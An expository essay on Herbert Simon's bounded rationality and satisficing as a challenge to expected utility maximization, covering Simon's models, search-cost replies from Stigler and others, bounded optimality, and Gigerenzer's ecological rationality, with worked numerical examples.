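# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and satisficing as an objection to expected utility maximization

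## Expected utility theory and what Simon put in its place

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and in much of philosophy. On this account, a rational agent gives each possible outcome of an action a number (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), a political scientist by training who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, argued from 1955 onward that people and organisations facing complicated decisions cannot do this. He held that they search through their options and take the first one that is good enough. He named this satisficing in 1956, and from 1957 he used "bounded rationality" for rational behaviour by an agent whose information, time and computing power are limited.

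In symbols, if an action a can lead to various outcomes s, with probabilities Pₐ(s) and utilities V(s), then

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) · V(s)

and expected utility maximization means choosing the action for which EU(a) is largest. Suppose a designer must choose between a salaried contract, worth 60 to her for certain, and a speculative project with a 0.3 chance of success. Success is worth 100 to her and failure 20. The project's expected utility is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, so she should sign the contract. The project becomes the better choice only if its chance of success rises above one half.

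John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave the formula its modern justification in the 1940s. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities, and laid down conditions on those preferences. The usual modern list has four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
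- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing C to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which is fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit. Philosophers defend the conditions partly with money-pump arguments, in which an agent that violates them pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started.

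The theorem guarantees that the agent's preferences can be represented as if the agent were maximizing expected utility, but it leaves open how the agent arrives at them. A soap film, similarly, settles into the shape with the least area without calculating it. So the fact that people do not calculate expected utilities does not refute von Neumann and Morgenstern. But some process has to produce such orderly preferences. An agent facing a new and complicated choice needs a procedure for getting from what it knows to what it does, and Simon wanted to know which procedures a real organism could run.

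### The 1955 model

Simon set out his answer in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), using much the same ingredients as the theory he meant to replace. There is a set A of alternatives open to the agent, and inside it a smaller set that the agent actually considers. There is a set S of possible outcomes. Each alternative a maps onto a subset of S, written Sₐ, which holds everything that might happen if the agent chooses a. Finally a payoff function V gives each outcome its value. Add probabilities and one can write down the expected utility rule, which Simon listed as one of three "classical" rules. (Another tells the agent to pick the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad, and the remaining one covers the case where each alternative has a single known outcome.)

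He then listed what the classical rules require. The agent must be able to describe every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. It must also assign each outcome a value and rank all of them consistently. The expected utility rule also requires definite probabilities.

Simon first simplified the payoff function, V, by letting it take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, any higher price as satisfactory, and any lower price as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level.

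Simon himself raised the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory prices for a house, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. He gave two answers. First, offers on a house often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he may never get to choose between the two prices. Second, where extra gains matter less and less to the agent, a function with only two values may be a decent approximation to a utility function with many.

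With payoffs in this form, the agent can follow a much shorter procedure. It picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, S′, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′. If it finds one, a satisfactory result is certain, and the agent has used no probabilities. It also needs far less information. It may start with only a vague idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it can refine that idea only for the outcomes it is aiming for.

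Read literally, the rule requires every possible outcome of the chosen act to be satisfactory. Most everyday acts carry some small chance of disaster, so an agent following the rule would be allowed to do very little unless it ignored remote possibilities. Simon admitted that the procedure does not guarantee that a suitable alternative exists, and he offered remedies later in the model.

Simon used chess to show how much work the procedure can save. He roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, which works out to around thirty options a turn. A machine that checked a billion variations a second would need some thirty million years to check them all. A player following Simon's procedure looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of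 them spoils it. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and examined fewer than 100 variations in each.

Two positions are a small sample, and the number of lines examined does not measure how good the resulting moves were. Simon also made clear that the saving depends on clearly won positions making up a good share of the positions that are really won. The shortcut fails where a player can seldom recognise a win.

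Simon also dropped the assumption that value lies on a single scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, and may have no rate at which to exchange one for another. Expected utility theory requires such a rate because it assigns each outcome a single number. In Simon's version, the payoff is a list of components V₁, V₂, …, each with its own threshold kᵢ, and an outcome is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. The job-hunter needs to know what salary is enough and what climate is bearable, but not how much salary would make up for a bad climate. The same method works for a group whose members want different things, with one component for each member.

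Several alternatives may meet all the thresholds. Simon's answer was that people usually examine alternatives one at a time, and that we can treat the first satisfactory one as their choice. The order of search therefore affects the result. Our house seller accepts whichever of the $16,000 and $25,000 offers comes first.

An agent may also find no satisfactory option. For this case, Simon let the aspiration level change with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. Lowering the level eventually makes some option satisfactory, while raising it narrows the options to a few. He called this a "vague principle" and gave no equation for it. An agent can also respond to failure by considering more alternatives, and a more persistent agent does more of this before lowering its aspiration level. Simon had given students and friends a problem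 in which one of the permitted choices could bring a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the permitted choices and kept trying to invent new ones.

### An organism in a maze

The 1955 paper is mostly about the chooser, while its sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), is about the chooser's environment. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in the sequel, where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize.

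Simon imagined a simple creature that needs food and can store only a limited amount of energy. It wanders through a maze of branching paths, with heaps of food at a few of the branch points, and can see a short way ahead. When it sees food, it goes there and eats; otherwise it keeps moving. Once it has enough, it rests. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, a later psychological study, treats this threshold as the creature's aspiration level.

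Four quantities settle whether the creature lives. Let p be the fraction of branch points that hold food, d the number of paths leading out of each point, v the number of moves ahead that the creature can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. The creature must spot food with at least v moves in hand, since it still has to walk there, so it gets H − v such looks, and its chance of starving before the next meal is

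(1 − p)^((H − v) · dᵛ)

Suppose, for illustration, that food lies at one point in a hundred, four paths leave each point, and the creature sees three moves ahead and can go twenty moves without eating. Each move then reveals 64 new points, and the creature has seventeen chances to spot food in time to reach it. Its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.99 to the power 1,088, or about 1 in 56,000, which gives it a 98 percent chance of surviving a thousand meals. If it sees only one move ahead, each move reveals just four new points, and its chance of starving before the next meal rises to 47 percent. Vision matters so much because the number of new points each move reveals grows exponentially with v, whereas extra storage only adds more chances to look. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows how much vision matters when food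 is rare.

The creature needs no utility function or probabilities, and it never compares one heap of food with another. Simon extended the model to several needs. If the creature also needs water, it can keep a separate store of each and search for whichever is running low, without deciding how much water a unit of food is worth.

In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, Simon recalled being so pleased with the paper that he turned it into a short story. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of one-way doors, with food on a table in a few of the rooms. He spends about three hours a day finding food and ten hours idle. His aspiration level rises when he discovers that he prefers white French bread to dark rye, and again when he later acquires a taste for ripe olives, so his searches get longer.

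The calculation shows only that the creature can survive in a fairly favorable environment, where food is scattered at random and there are no predators or rivals for the food. A competitor that found food faster could eat everything in the maze, and the creature's way of searching might then no longer be good enough to keep it alive.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two papers supply the material for an objection to expected utility maximization:

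1. To maximize expected utility, an agent must know its options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities, and must be able to rank all the outcomes.
2. Real agents in complex situations lack this knowledge, and could not compute the answer even if they had it.
3. A standard of rational choice must be one that the agent can use.
4. So maximizing expected utility is neither a good description of such agents nor the right standard for them.

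The conclusion contains two claims, and Simon was not equally committed to both. The descriptive claim, that people do not choose by maximizing expected utility, depends only on the first two premises, and he asserted it throughout his career. In 1955 he presented it as an "empirical proposition", writing that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people in complex situations perform these computations, or could. In his 1978 Nobel lecture he complained that economists had neglected the descriptive theory of decision making and left it largely to psychologists, sociologists and political scientists. By 1999 he wrote, in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, that expected utility maximization was "rapidly disappearing as the core of the theory of human rationality" because of contrary evidence.

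Simon was more careful, at least in 1955, about the normative claim that people *should* not be held to the maximizing standard. He said at the start that he would assume, without arguing for it, that "economic man" needed revising. At the end he suggested only that his definitions "might have normative as well as descriptive value", for example in problems too big for any computer then in prospect. He came closest to the third premise when he remarked that how an organism should behave given its limits is a separate question from how it could come to act more rationally, as "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model".

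A defender of expected utility will contest that third premise. A ship's navigator in fog cannot know the ship's true position, yet we judge the navigator's method by how well it finds that position. Perhaps expected utility is similarly a criterion for judging decisions rather than a procedure for making them. The premise is close to trivial if "standard" means a procedure, but it needs an argument if "standard" means a criterion, and Simon did not give one in 1955. He even conceded that deciding which of two procedures is more rational will usually require a broader criterion that covers both.

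Simon could reply that a navigator can check the chart once the fog lifts, but in a chess middle game with 10²⁴ continuations, the player and anyone watching may never learn which move was best. A standard that nobody can apply is not much use. Even so, we can often tell that one move is worse than another without knowing which is best, so the standard still has some use.

### A laboratory test

Simon had little data in 1955. He said he had chosen his simplifications "on the basis of casual empiricism" and left it to others to find out how often people use them.

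Final choices alone are poor evidence of whether someone satisfices or maximizes. If she chooses an inferior option, she may never have looked at the better one, and on that assumption nearly any pattern of choices fits the satisficing model. If she always searches in the same order, her satisficing looks just like maximizing. An observer could rank the satisfactory options by how early she meets them, put the unsatisfactory ones below, and say that she always picks the highest-ranked option available.

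Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), got round this by recording what people had selected at each moment while they were deciding. Their subjects, undergraduates at New York University, chose among sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. A set held 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option took either three or seven operations to work out. In the main experiment, with 76 subjects and 1,066 choice sets, subjects could change their selection at any time within two minutes. Payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so it was in their interest to select the best option they had found so far and switch whenever they found a better one.

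In an ordinary version of the task, with no time limit and payment only for the final choice, 22 subjects failed to find the best option in 38 percent of rounds and missed out on 17 percent of the available money. The failure rate rose from 7 percent with ten simple options to 65 percent with forty complicated ones.

The moment-by-moment records fit Simon's description well. When subjects switched options, they nearly always switched to one worth more, as people would if they were considering the options one at a time, and 68 of the 76 did so more consistently than random clicking could explain. They also tended to keep searching while their current option was below a certain value and to stop once it was above. A single threshold for each type of choice set, shared by all subjects, accounted for about 86 percent of the decisions to stop or continue with simple options and about 78 percent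 with complicated ones, compared with 50 percent by chance. Caplin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that people look at every option but make arithmetic mistakes. When fitted to the data, this model predicted a failure rate of 44 percent for the forty complicated options in the main experiment, but the actual rate was 81 percent.

But a threshold is not in itself evidence against maximizing. In the ordinary version of this task, an expected utility maximizer who finds it tiresome to work out each sum should use a fixed threshold too. The optimal threshold r is the value at which the expected gain from one more look just equals its cost:

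∫ (z − r) dF(z) = κ/q, taken over all values z above r

Here F is the distribution of the options' values, κ is the search cost per period, and q is the chance that one period of search is enough to work out an option. The two theories differ in how the threshold moves.

Harder sums raise κ/q, so r should fall, and it did. In the main experiment, with ten options, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for simple sums and $6.36 for complicated ones. The number of options does not appear in the equation, so it should not affect r, but the threshold rose as options were added. With simple sums it went from $9.54 for ten options to $11.18 for twenty and $15.54 for forty, and in the ordinary version of the task it rose similarly, from $10.05 to $16.38. If the subjects were searching optimally and valued each dollar equally, those last two figures would imply that reading a simple sum cost them about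 32 cents with ten options on the screen and about 6 cents with forty, although the sums were no easier.

In the main experiment, further search became less likely to affect a subject's payment as time passed, so an optimal searcher should have gradually lowered her threshold. The researchers found no sign that subjects did this. Of the relevant comparisons, 32 percent went against a model with a declining threshold, compared with 24 percent for a model with a fixed one.

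So the thresholds varied with difficulty as optimal search predicts, but their response to set size and the clock did not match its predictions. Caplin and colleagues suggest that subjects may have been using a rule of thumb that does well enough across many settings, which matches Simon's view. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know in advance what is on offer, and a larger selection can be a good reason to search longer. The students may have brought that habit into the experiment, even though the instructions had shown them a graph of the exact distribution of prizes.

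## The reply that satisficing is optimization with the costs of thinking included

Looking for options and thinking about them take time and money. Someone who stops at a good-enough option may have judged that a better one would not be worth the search. Many economists answer Simon that satisficing is optimization under constraints. On this view, the person maximizes expected utility after counting the time and money spent on search and calculation, and the aspiration level is one more quantity to optimize.

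### When to stop looking

The classic model comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), which starts from the fact that sellers charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for identical Chevrolets. A buyer can save money by asking around, but each further inquiry tends to save less than the one before.

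In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. If she asks more sellers and takes the lowest price, she pays an average of $2.25 with two, $2.125 with three, and about $2.06 with four. She should keep asking as long as the expected saving from one more inquiry exceeds its cost. If an inquiry costs 10 cents and she wants a single unit, she should ask three sellers, since the third inquiry saves 12.5 cents on average and a fourth would save 6.25 cents.

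Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, even though she has nothing to gain from the other two if the first charges $2. She does better to decide after each quotation whether to continue. As long as she has heard only $3, another inquiry has an even chance of saving her a dollar, so it is worth 50 cents and costs 10. She should keep asking until she hears $2 and then buy. With plenty of sellers to ask, this cuts her average outlay, including inquiries, from $2.425 to $2.20. A satisficer with an aspiration level of $2 would behave in exactly the same way.

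The result holds more widely. The optimal threshold in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment came from a version of what McMillan and Rothschild call the classical search problem, in which each random draw has a fixed cost. But the economist Roy Radner, in *Satisficing*, pointed out that in some fairly simple search problems no aspiration level describes the best policy, even one that changes with what the searcher has seen so far. In those problems a satisficer does something different from an optimizer.

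### Selling a house in four days

Simon had worked out an optimal aspiration level six years before Stigler's paper, in the appendix to his 1955 article, though his Nobel lecture mistakenly places it in the 1956 one. He showed that a house seller who wants the highest average price should accept an offer if it is higher than the price she can expect if she refuses it and chooses as well as possible among later offers. If she is certain to sell on the final day if she hasn't already, she can work backward from that day to find the lowest price she should accept on each earlier day.

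Suppose one offer arrives each day for four days, every price from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the fourth day. That last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on day three she should refuse anything lower. Half of the day-three offers are higher, and these average $17,500. Reaching day three with the house unsold is therefore worth

½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250

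which is her acceptance price for day two. The same step gives $16,953 for day one, and an average sale price of $17,417 for the whole plan.

A satisficer who settles on $15,000 and sticks to it for the first three days averages $17,188, only 1.3 percent less than the optimizer. But on day one she accepts offers between $15,000 and $16,953, about a fifth of all offers, while the optimizer refuses them. Similar earnings are therefore poor evidence that two people are following the same rule.

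Simon noted that the optimal plan requires the seller to have "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers. Suppose she is wrong, and offers actually run from $8,000 to $14,000. She then refuses everything for three days and takes whatever comes on the fourth. She averages $11,000, and the satisficer who insists on $15,000 does no better.

Simon had in mind a more flexible seller with "a more bumbling kind of rationality", who starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. A crude version of this seller, who starts at $15,000 and cuts the price by $1,500 a day, averages $11,840 in the weak market. Someone who knew the true range could average $12,450 there.

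But the comparison is unfair to optimization, because an optimizer unsure of the range would learn from the offers too. Suppose she thinks the strong market and the weak one equally likely. An offer below $10,000 proves that the market is weak, and one above $14,000 proves that it is strong. A first offer in between raises the probability of the weak market to 62.5 percent, because such offers are more common there. If she accounts for these revisions when she works backward, she averages $17,149 in the strong market and $12,185 in the weak one, which is more than the price-cutter gets in either.

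| Seller's rule | Average price, offers $10,000–$20,000 | Average price, offers $8,000–$14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the strong market | $17,417 | $11,000 |
| $15,000 for three days | $17,188 | $11,000 |
| $15,000, cut by $1,500 a day | $16,959 | $11,840 |
| Optimizer who learns which market she is in | $17,149 | $12,185 |
| Best plan for the weak market | $16,024 | $12,450 |

The first optimizer lost money because she was certain of a wrong model, not because she optimized. Economists have also studied optimizers who learn. *Expected-Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning* (Harstad and Postlewaite 1979) models a searcher who does not know the distribution of prices. But the learner in the table had a good deal of help, since one of her two hypotheses was exactly right, and even her toy problem takes a page of arithmetic. Stigler himself admitted that a buyer in a wholly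 new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching is rational, but he left that problem to others.

### Deciding how to decide

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Adding the cost of thinking makes the optimization problem bigger, because an optimizer who could not work out her best choice must now also work out the costs and benefits of calculating it more accurately. Simon allowed that, in the long run, an aspiration level that adjusts to experience might lead to the same choices as optimal search, but he denied that anyone reaches those choices by solving the optimization problem.

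The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, raised a related difficulty in 1967. Suppose you have to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, and expected utility theory assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. To comply with the theory, you would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. In a draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" that it could not.

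Say the prize is $10. A blind guess has one chance in ten, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit guarantees the full $10, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than $9. To decide, you need to know what the computation will cost, and you could spend an hour comparing algorithms first. Whether that hour is well spent is another decision, and you could spend time on that one too. Every attempt to optimize the thinking seems to require more thinking one level up, without end.

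The economist Barton Lipman tried to show that this regress is harmless. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), he describes an agent who can take either $100 or a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. She can understand the rule without knowing what it will pay. Lipman treats the payment as uncertain to her and adds to her options every way she has of finding out. She may be uncertain about those too, so he adds the ways of resolving that uncertainty, and so on.

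Lipman continues the sequence past the finite levels because they generally leave out some procedures, such as one that uses a calculation from every finite level. He proved that the sequence reaches a stage at which nothing is left to add, provided there is some limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. The model then contains every option the agent has, including every way of thinking further, along with her uncertainty about each. Lipman argues that we then have to assume she picks what looks best to her, because she would have no reason to pick anything else.

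This defends the economist who models a limited agent as an optimizer, but it gives the agent herself little help, because only the modeller climbs the levels. The proof shows that a suitable model exists but not how to build it, and it takes her perceptions as given, however mistaken. Our house seller who was sure that offers started at $10,000 would count as optimal in this sense. To predict what she will do, an economist still has to find out how she sees her problem, which is what Simon had been urging economists to study.

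The philosopher David Thorstad responds differently. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), he imagines someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and she takes the first that qualifies. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up in a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. Her method was sensible but the booking was poor, which raises the question of whether she acted rationally.

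Simon's definition suggests that she did. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon wrote that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Thorstad thinks this conflates two questions. He would judge the booking against the other rooms she could have booked, and her method against the other methods she could have used, counting the effort of thinking only in the second comparison. She could then have deliberated rationally but booked irrationally.

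The same separation deals with the regress. A person faces a problem about how to deliberate only where she has real options, probably at the first few levels. Each of those problems has its own best answer, and an answer at a lower level can be correct even if she hasn't solved the problems above it. Thorstad argues that satisficing alone does not stop the regress, because someone still has to set the aspiration level, choose an order of search and decide when to lower the standard. The price-cutter in our example had to choose a starting price of $15,000 and a daily cut of $1,500.

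Thorstad's solution works as an account of how to judge a decision, but it doesn't tell the hotel-booker which method to use. To find the best one, she would still have to compare methods, which takes time and effort. In practice she will stop thinking without having proved that she stopped at the best point.

### Optimizing the program

A designer can do some of this work before the agent faces any decision. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built this idea into a definition of rationality for machines. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), ask which program a given machine should run. Let M be the machine and **E** the set of environments it might face, each with a probability p(E). A utility function U, chosen by the designer, scores the history that results when M runs a program l in environment E. The program's value is its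 average score,

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(history of E when M runs l)

and the bounded-optimal program is the best one the machine can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l that M can run

Perfect rationality means choosing the best of all possible ways of responding to the environment, including ways that no program on the machine M could carry out in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time first. Under bounded optimality, slowness lowers a program's score. Among all the programs that fit on an eight-megabyte computer, at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions, whether or not anyone can find it.

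Russell and Subramanian work through a case with three routines and a deadline that may fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The routines take two, five and seven seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The seven-second routine finishes in time only 30 percent of the time, so its expected value when run alone is 0.21. The five-second routine finishes half the time and has an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. The engineer makes this comparison in advance, so the machine only has to run the five-second routine.

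Bounded optimality makes the machine's limits part of the definition of rational behaviour, as Simon wanted. A bounded-optimal agent need not represent utilities or probabilities, and for some machines and environments the best program may well be an aspiration-level rule. But bounded optimality still requires maximizing the probability-weighted average of a single utility function, and now applies that requirement to programs. Russell and Subramanian say that Simon's satisficing models have descriptive value but never led to a general account of how to design a limited agent.

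The designer has limits too. Russell and Subramanian could prove that a program was bounded-optimal for simple tasks such as sorting mail, but they wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" the bounded-optimal program for chess. Natural selection can also design programs, without calculating anything, but it only favours the better of the variants that happen to arise, so we can't assume that it has found the best program a brain could run. A program that was best in past environments may also do badly in a new one, as the plan for the strong housing market did in the weak one.

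Psychologists have turned the same idea into a research method. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Researchers using the method add cognitive limits to a rational model and work out which mental process would make the best use of those resources. Lieder and Griffiths argue that this can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality, since a process that works well overall may still produce systematic mistakes. But the explanation depends on good evidence for the limits, because a researcher who is free to choose them after seeing the mistakes can make almost any mistake look optimal.

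### Must an agent be able to use the standard?

Simon's objection assumes that a standard of rational choice must be one the agent can use. This is more plausible if the standard is a procedure for making choices than if it is a criterion for judging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but nobody would use them to teach children to add.

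Simon used the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, to argue that there is no point in prescribing a solution that no practical procedure can find. That is surely right as advice to the salesman, but a shorter route is still better than a longer one, whether or not anyone can find the shortest. Similarly, the average sale price was the criterion for every row of the house-selling table, including the rows for sellers who never calculated an average.

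"Good enough" is a poor criterion of rational choice. Thorstad takes an example from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no added delay or uncertainty. Her choice is rational if any satisfactory choice is, but it is hard to see why turning down the extra money would be rational when she could at least have given it away. Simon's defence of satisficing doesn't cover her, because it rests on the difficulty of finding and comparing options, which she doesn't face.

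So the premise fails if it is about criteria, and Simon's argument does not refute expected utility maximization as a way of judging decisions. But applying the criterion requires probabilities and values, and it cannot rank options when nobody can estimate these even roughly.

### Behaving as if

Simon also assumed that an agent must know its options, their outcomes and the probabilities in order to maximize expected utility. Milton Friedman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, had argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, so it doesn't matter whether businessmen perform the calculations, provided that they behave as if they did. Habit, imitation or a well-designed program might produce the right choices without the knowledge Simon thought necessary. His assumption is therefore too strong as a claim about what maximizing behaviour logically requires.

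Simon replied that people's choices fail even this weaker test. In some experiments, for example, subjects guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 percent X and 30 percent O, and they are rewarded for each correct guess. Always guessing X would make them right 70 percent of the time, but subjects almost never do this. They look for patterns and end up guessing X about 70 percent of the time, which makes them right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The effort of thinking can't explain this, because always guessing X also takes less effort.

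Simon also answered Friedman's point about predictions. Utility maximization predicts that people buy less of a good when its price rises, and economists often cite the fact that they do. Simon quoted Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, who had shown that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, predict the same thing. A higher price shrinks what a household can afford, so even careless shoppers will tend to buy less. Friedman had compared economic theory to the law of falling bodies, which is useful although it ignores air resistance. Simon answered that the law is useful only where air resistance is small, and that nobody should use it to predict how a heavy object sinks in molasses.

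A defender could still say that the subjects in the guessing experiment suspected a pattern, which made looking for one worthwhile. This may be true at first, but the suspicion should fade as the patterns fail. One can make nearly any choice look optimal by assuming the right beliefs or the right amount of mental effort, so a test of the as-if theory has to establish these independently of the choices they are meant to explain. Caplin, Dean and Martin came close to doing so in their search experiment, and their subjects would count as optimal searchers only if equally hard sums took much less effort to read when there were more of them on the screen.

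## Gigerenzer's ecological rationality and when simple rules do better

Economists who treat satisficing as optimization under constraints assume that more thinking would improve a decision if it took no time or effort. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the 1970s catalogued the errors that rules of thumb lead to, also took full calculation as the standard of accuracy. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects this assumption. He argues that in some environments a rule that ignores most of the information is more accurate than a calculation that uses all of it, and also requires less effort. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) object to treating simple rules as second-best.

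Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it fits the environment where people use it, and he measures the fit by results such as profits or correct predictions. The idea goes back to Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the environment and the agent's computing power. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complained in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* that psychologists had mostly studied computing power without the environment.

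### Four kinds of environment

In *Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions* (2022), Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs sort decisions by what the agent can know and judge satisficing differently in each class.

| Environment | What the agent can know | Example | Verdict on satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | All outcomes and their probabilities | Roulette | Worse than optimizing, unless the agent has to search for its options |
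| Ambiguity | All outcomes, but not their probabilities | Betting on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours | No separate verdict; an agent that can draw samples may estimate the odds and then optimize |
| Intractability | The whole problem, but it is too large to solve | Chess | Can do better than complex methods; no kind of strategy is best in general |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the possible outcomes | Planning a picnic | Can be the best the agent can do, if the rule suits the environment |

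The exception under risk covers the search problems of the previous section, where an aspiration level is often the optimal policy. It also covers the problem of an employer who sees candidates in random order and must accept or refuse each on the spot. She maximizes her chance of hiring the best candidate by turning down the first 37 percent and then taking the first who is better than all of them.

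There is evidence from chess that people satisfice when problems are intractable. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) examined hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players and found that a satisficing model predicted the effects of complexity better than maximization models did.

The picnic example comes from Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended expected utility theory to agents who supply their own probabilities. Savage's agent follows the proverb "look before you leap" and plans for everything that might happen. In a passage quoted in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess on this principle. He meant his theory for what he called small worlds, in which the agent can list every possibility beforehand.

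Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage drew this limit. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. If her gut feelings conflict, she has to revise them until they agree. To do this, she must consider in advance every piece of news she might receive. In a large world she will miss some, and when she receives news she didn't consider, she may have good reason to rethink her probabilities from scratch, which the theory does not allow. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory where the agent cannot consider every possibility in advance.

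Artinger and colleagues conclude that nobody should apply expected utility theory under uncertainty. Savage's son Sam, in Probability Management's *Decision Analysis in the Chance Age* (2025), takes the picnic remark as a comment on what was practical in the 1950s, and compares his father to Newton, who did not tell people to start building rockets. Sam's reading suits the picnic less well than chess, where faster computers have helped enormously, because computing power does not by itself reveal possibilities that nobody has thought of. A planner can add an outcome called "something else" and give it a probability, but she also has to say how good or bad it would be without knowing what it is.

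### Which city is larger?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed a rule called take-the-best for questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right among the pairs it can tell apart. For example, when only one of two German cities has a football team in the top league, that city is the larger one 87 percent of the time. The rule has five steps:

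1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess. If you know both, continue.
2. Look up both cities on the cue with the highest validity.
3. Check whether the cue tells them apart, which it does if one city is known to have the feature and the other is not.
4. If it does, stop searching. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the next-best cue.
5. Choose the city that has the feature, or guess if you have run out of cues.

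Neither Hamburg nor Cologne is the national capital. Both have been exposition sites, have a top-league team and are on the Intercity railway, so the first four cues do not distinguish them. The fifth cue, with a validity of 77 percent, is whether the city is a state capital. Only Hamburg is, so the search stops and the answer is Hamburg, which is correct (1.65 million people against 0.95 million in the data). The next cue would have favoured Cologne, whose licence plates begin with a single letter. Someone who counted all nine cues would have found five positive ones for each city and had to guess.

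Like satisficing, take-the-best stops early. It stops at the first cue that decides between the options, as Simon's house seller stops at the first acceptable offer. Some of its variants violate transitivity, which expected utility theory requires. This does not trouble Gigerenzer, because he judges rules by their success. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey that found little or no evidence that such inconsistencies leave people worse off in an uncertain world.

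Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using simulated people who differed in how much they knew about the cities. They mainly compared it with multiple regression, the standard statistical method that weights each cue to fit the data as closely as possible. Take-the-best averaged 65.8 percent correct answers and regression 65.7 percent. Take-the-best used about six pieces of information per question, while regression used all twenty. But the regression weights were fitted to the same cities that appeared in the questions, so the comparison did not test prediction.

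Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), with 20 data sets on subjects ranging from school dropout rates to property prices. They fitted each method to half the cases and used it to predict the other half. Regression used 7.7 cues on average and take-the-best 2.4. On the cases used for fitting, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On the new cases, regression fell to 68 percent and take-the-best to 71 percent.

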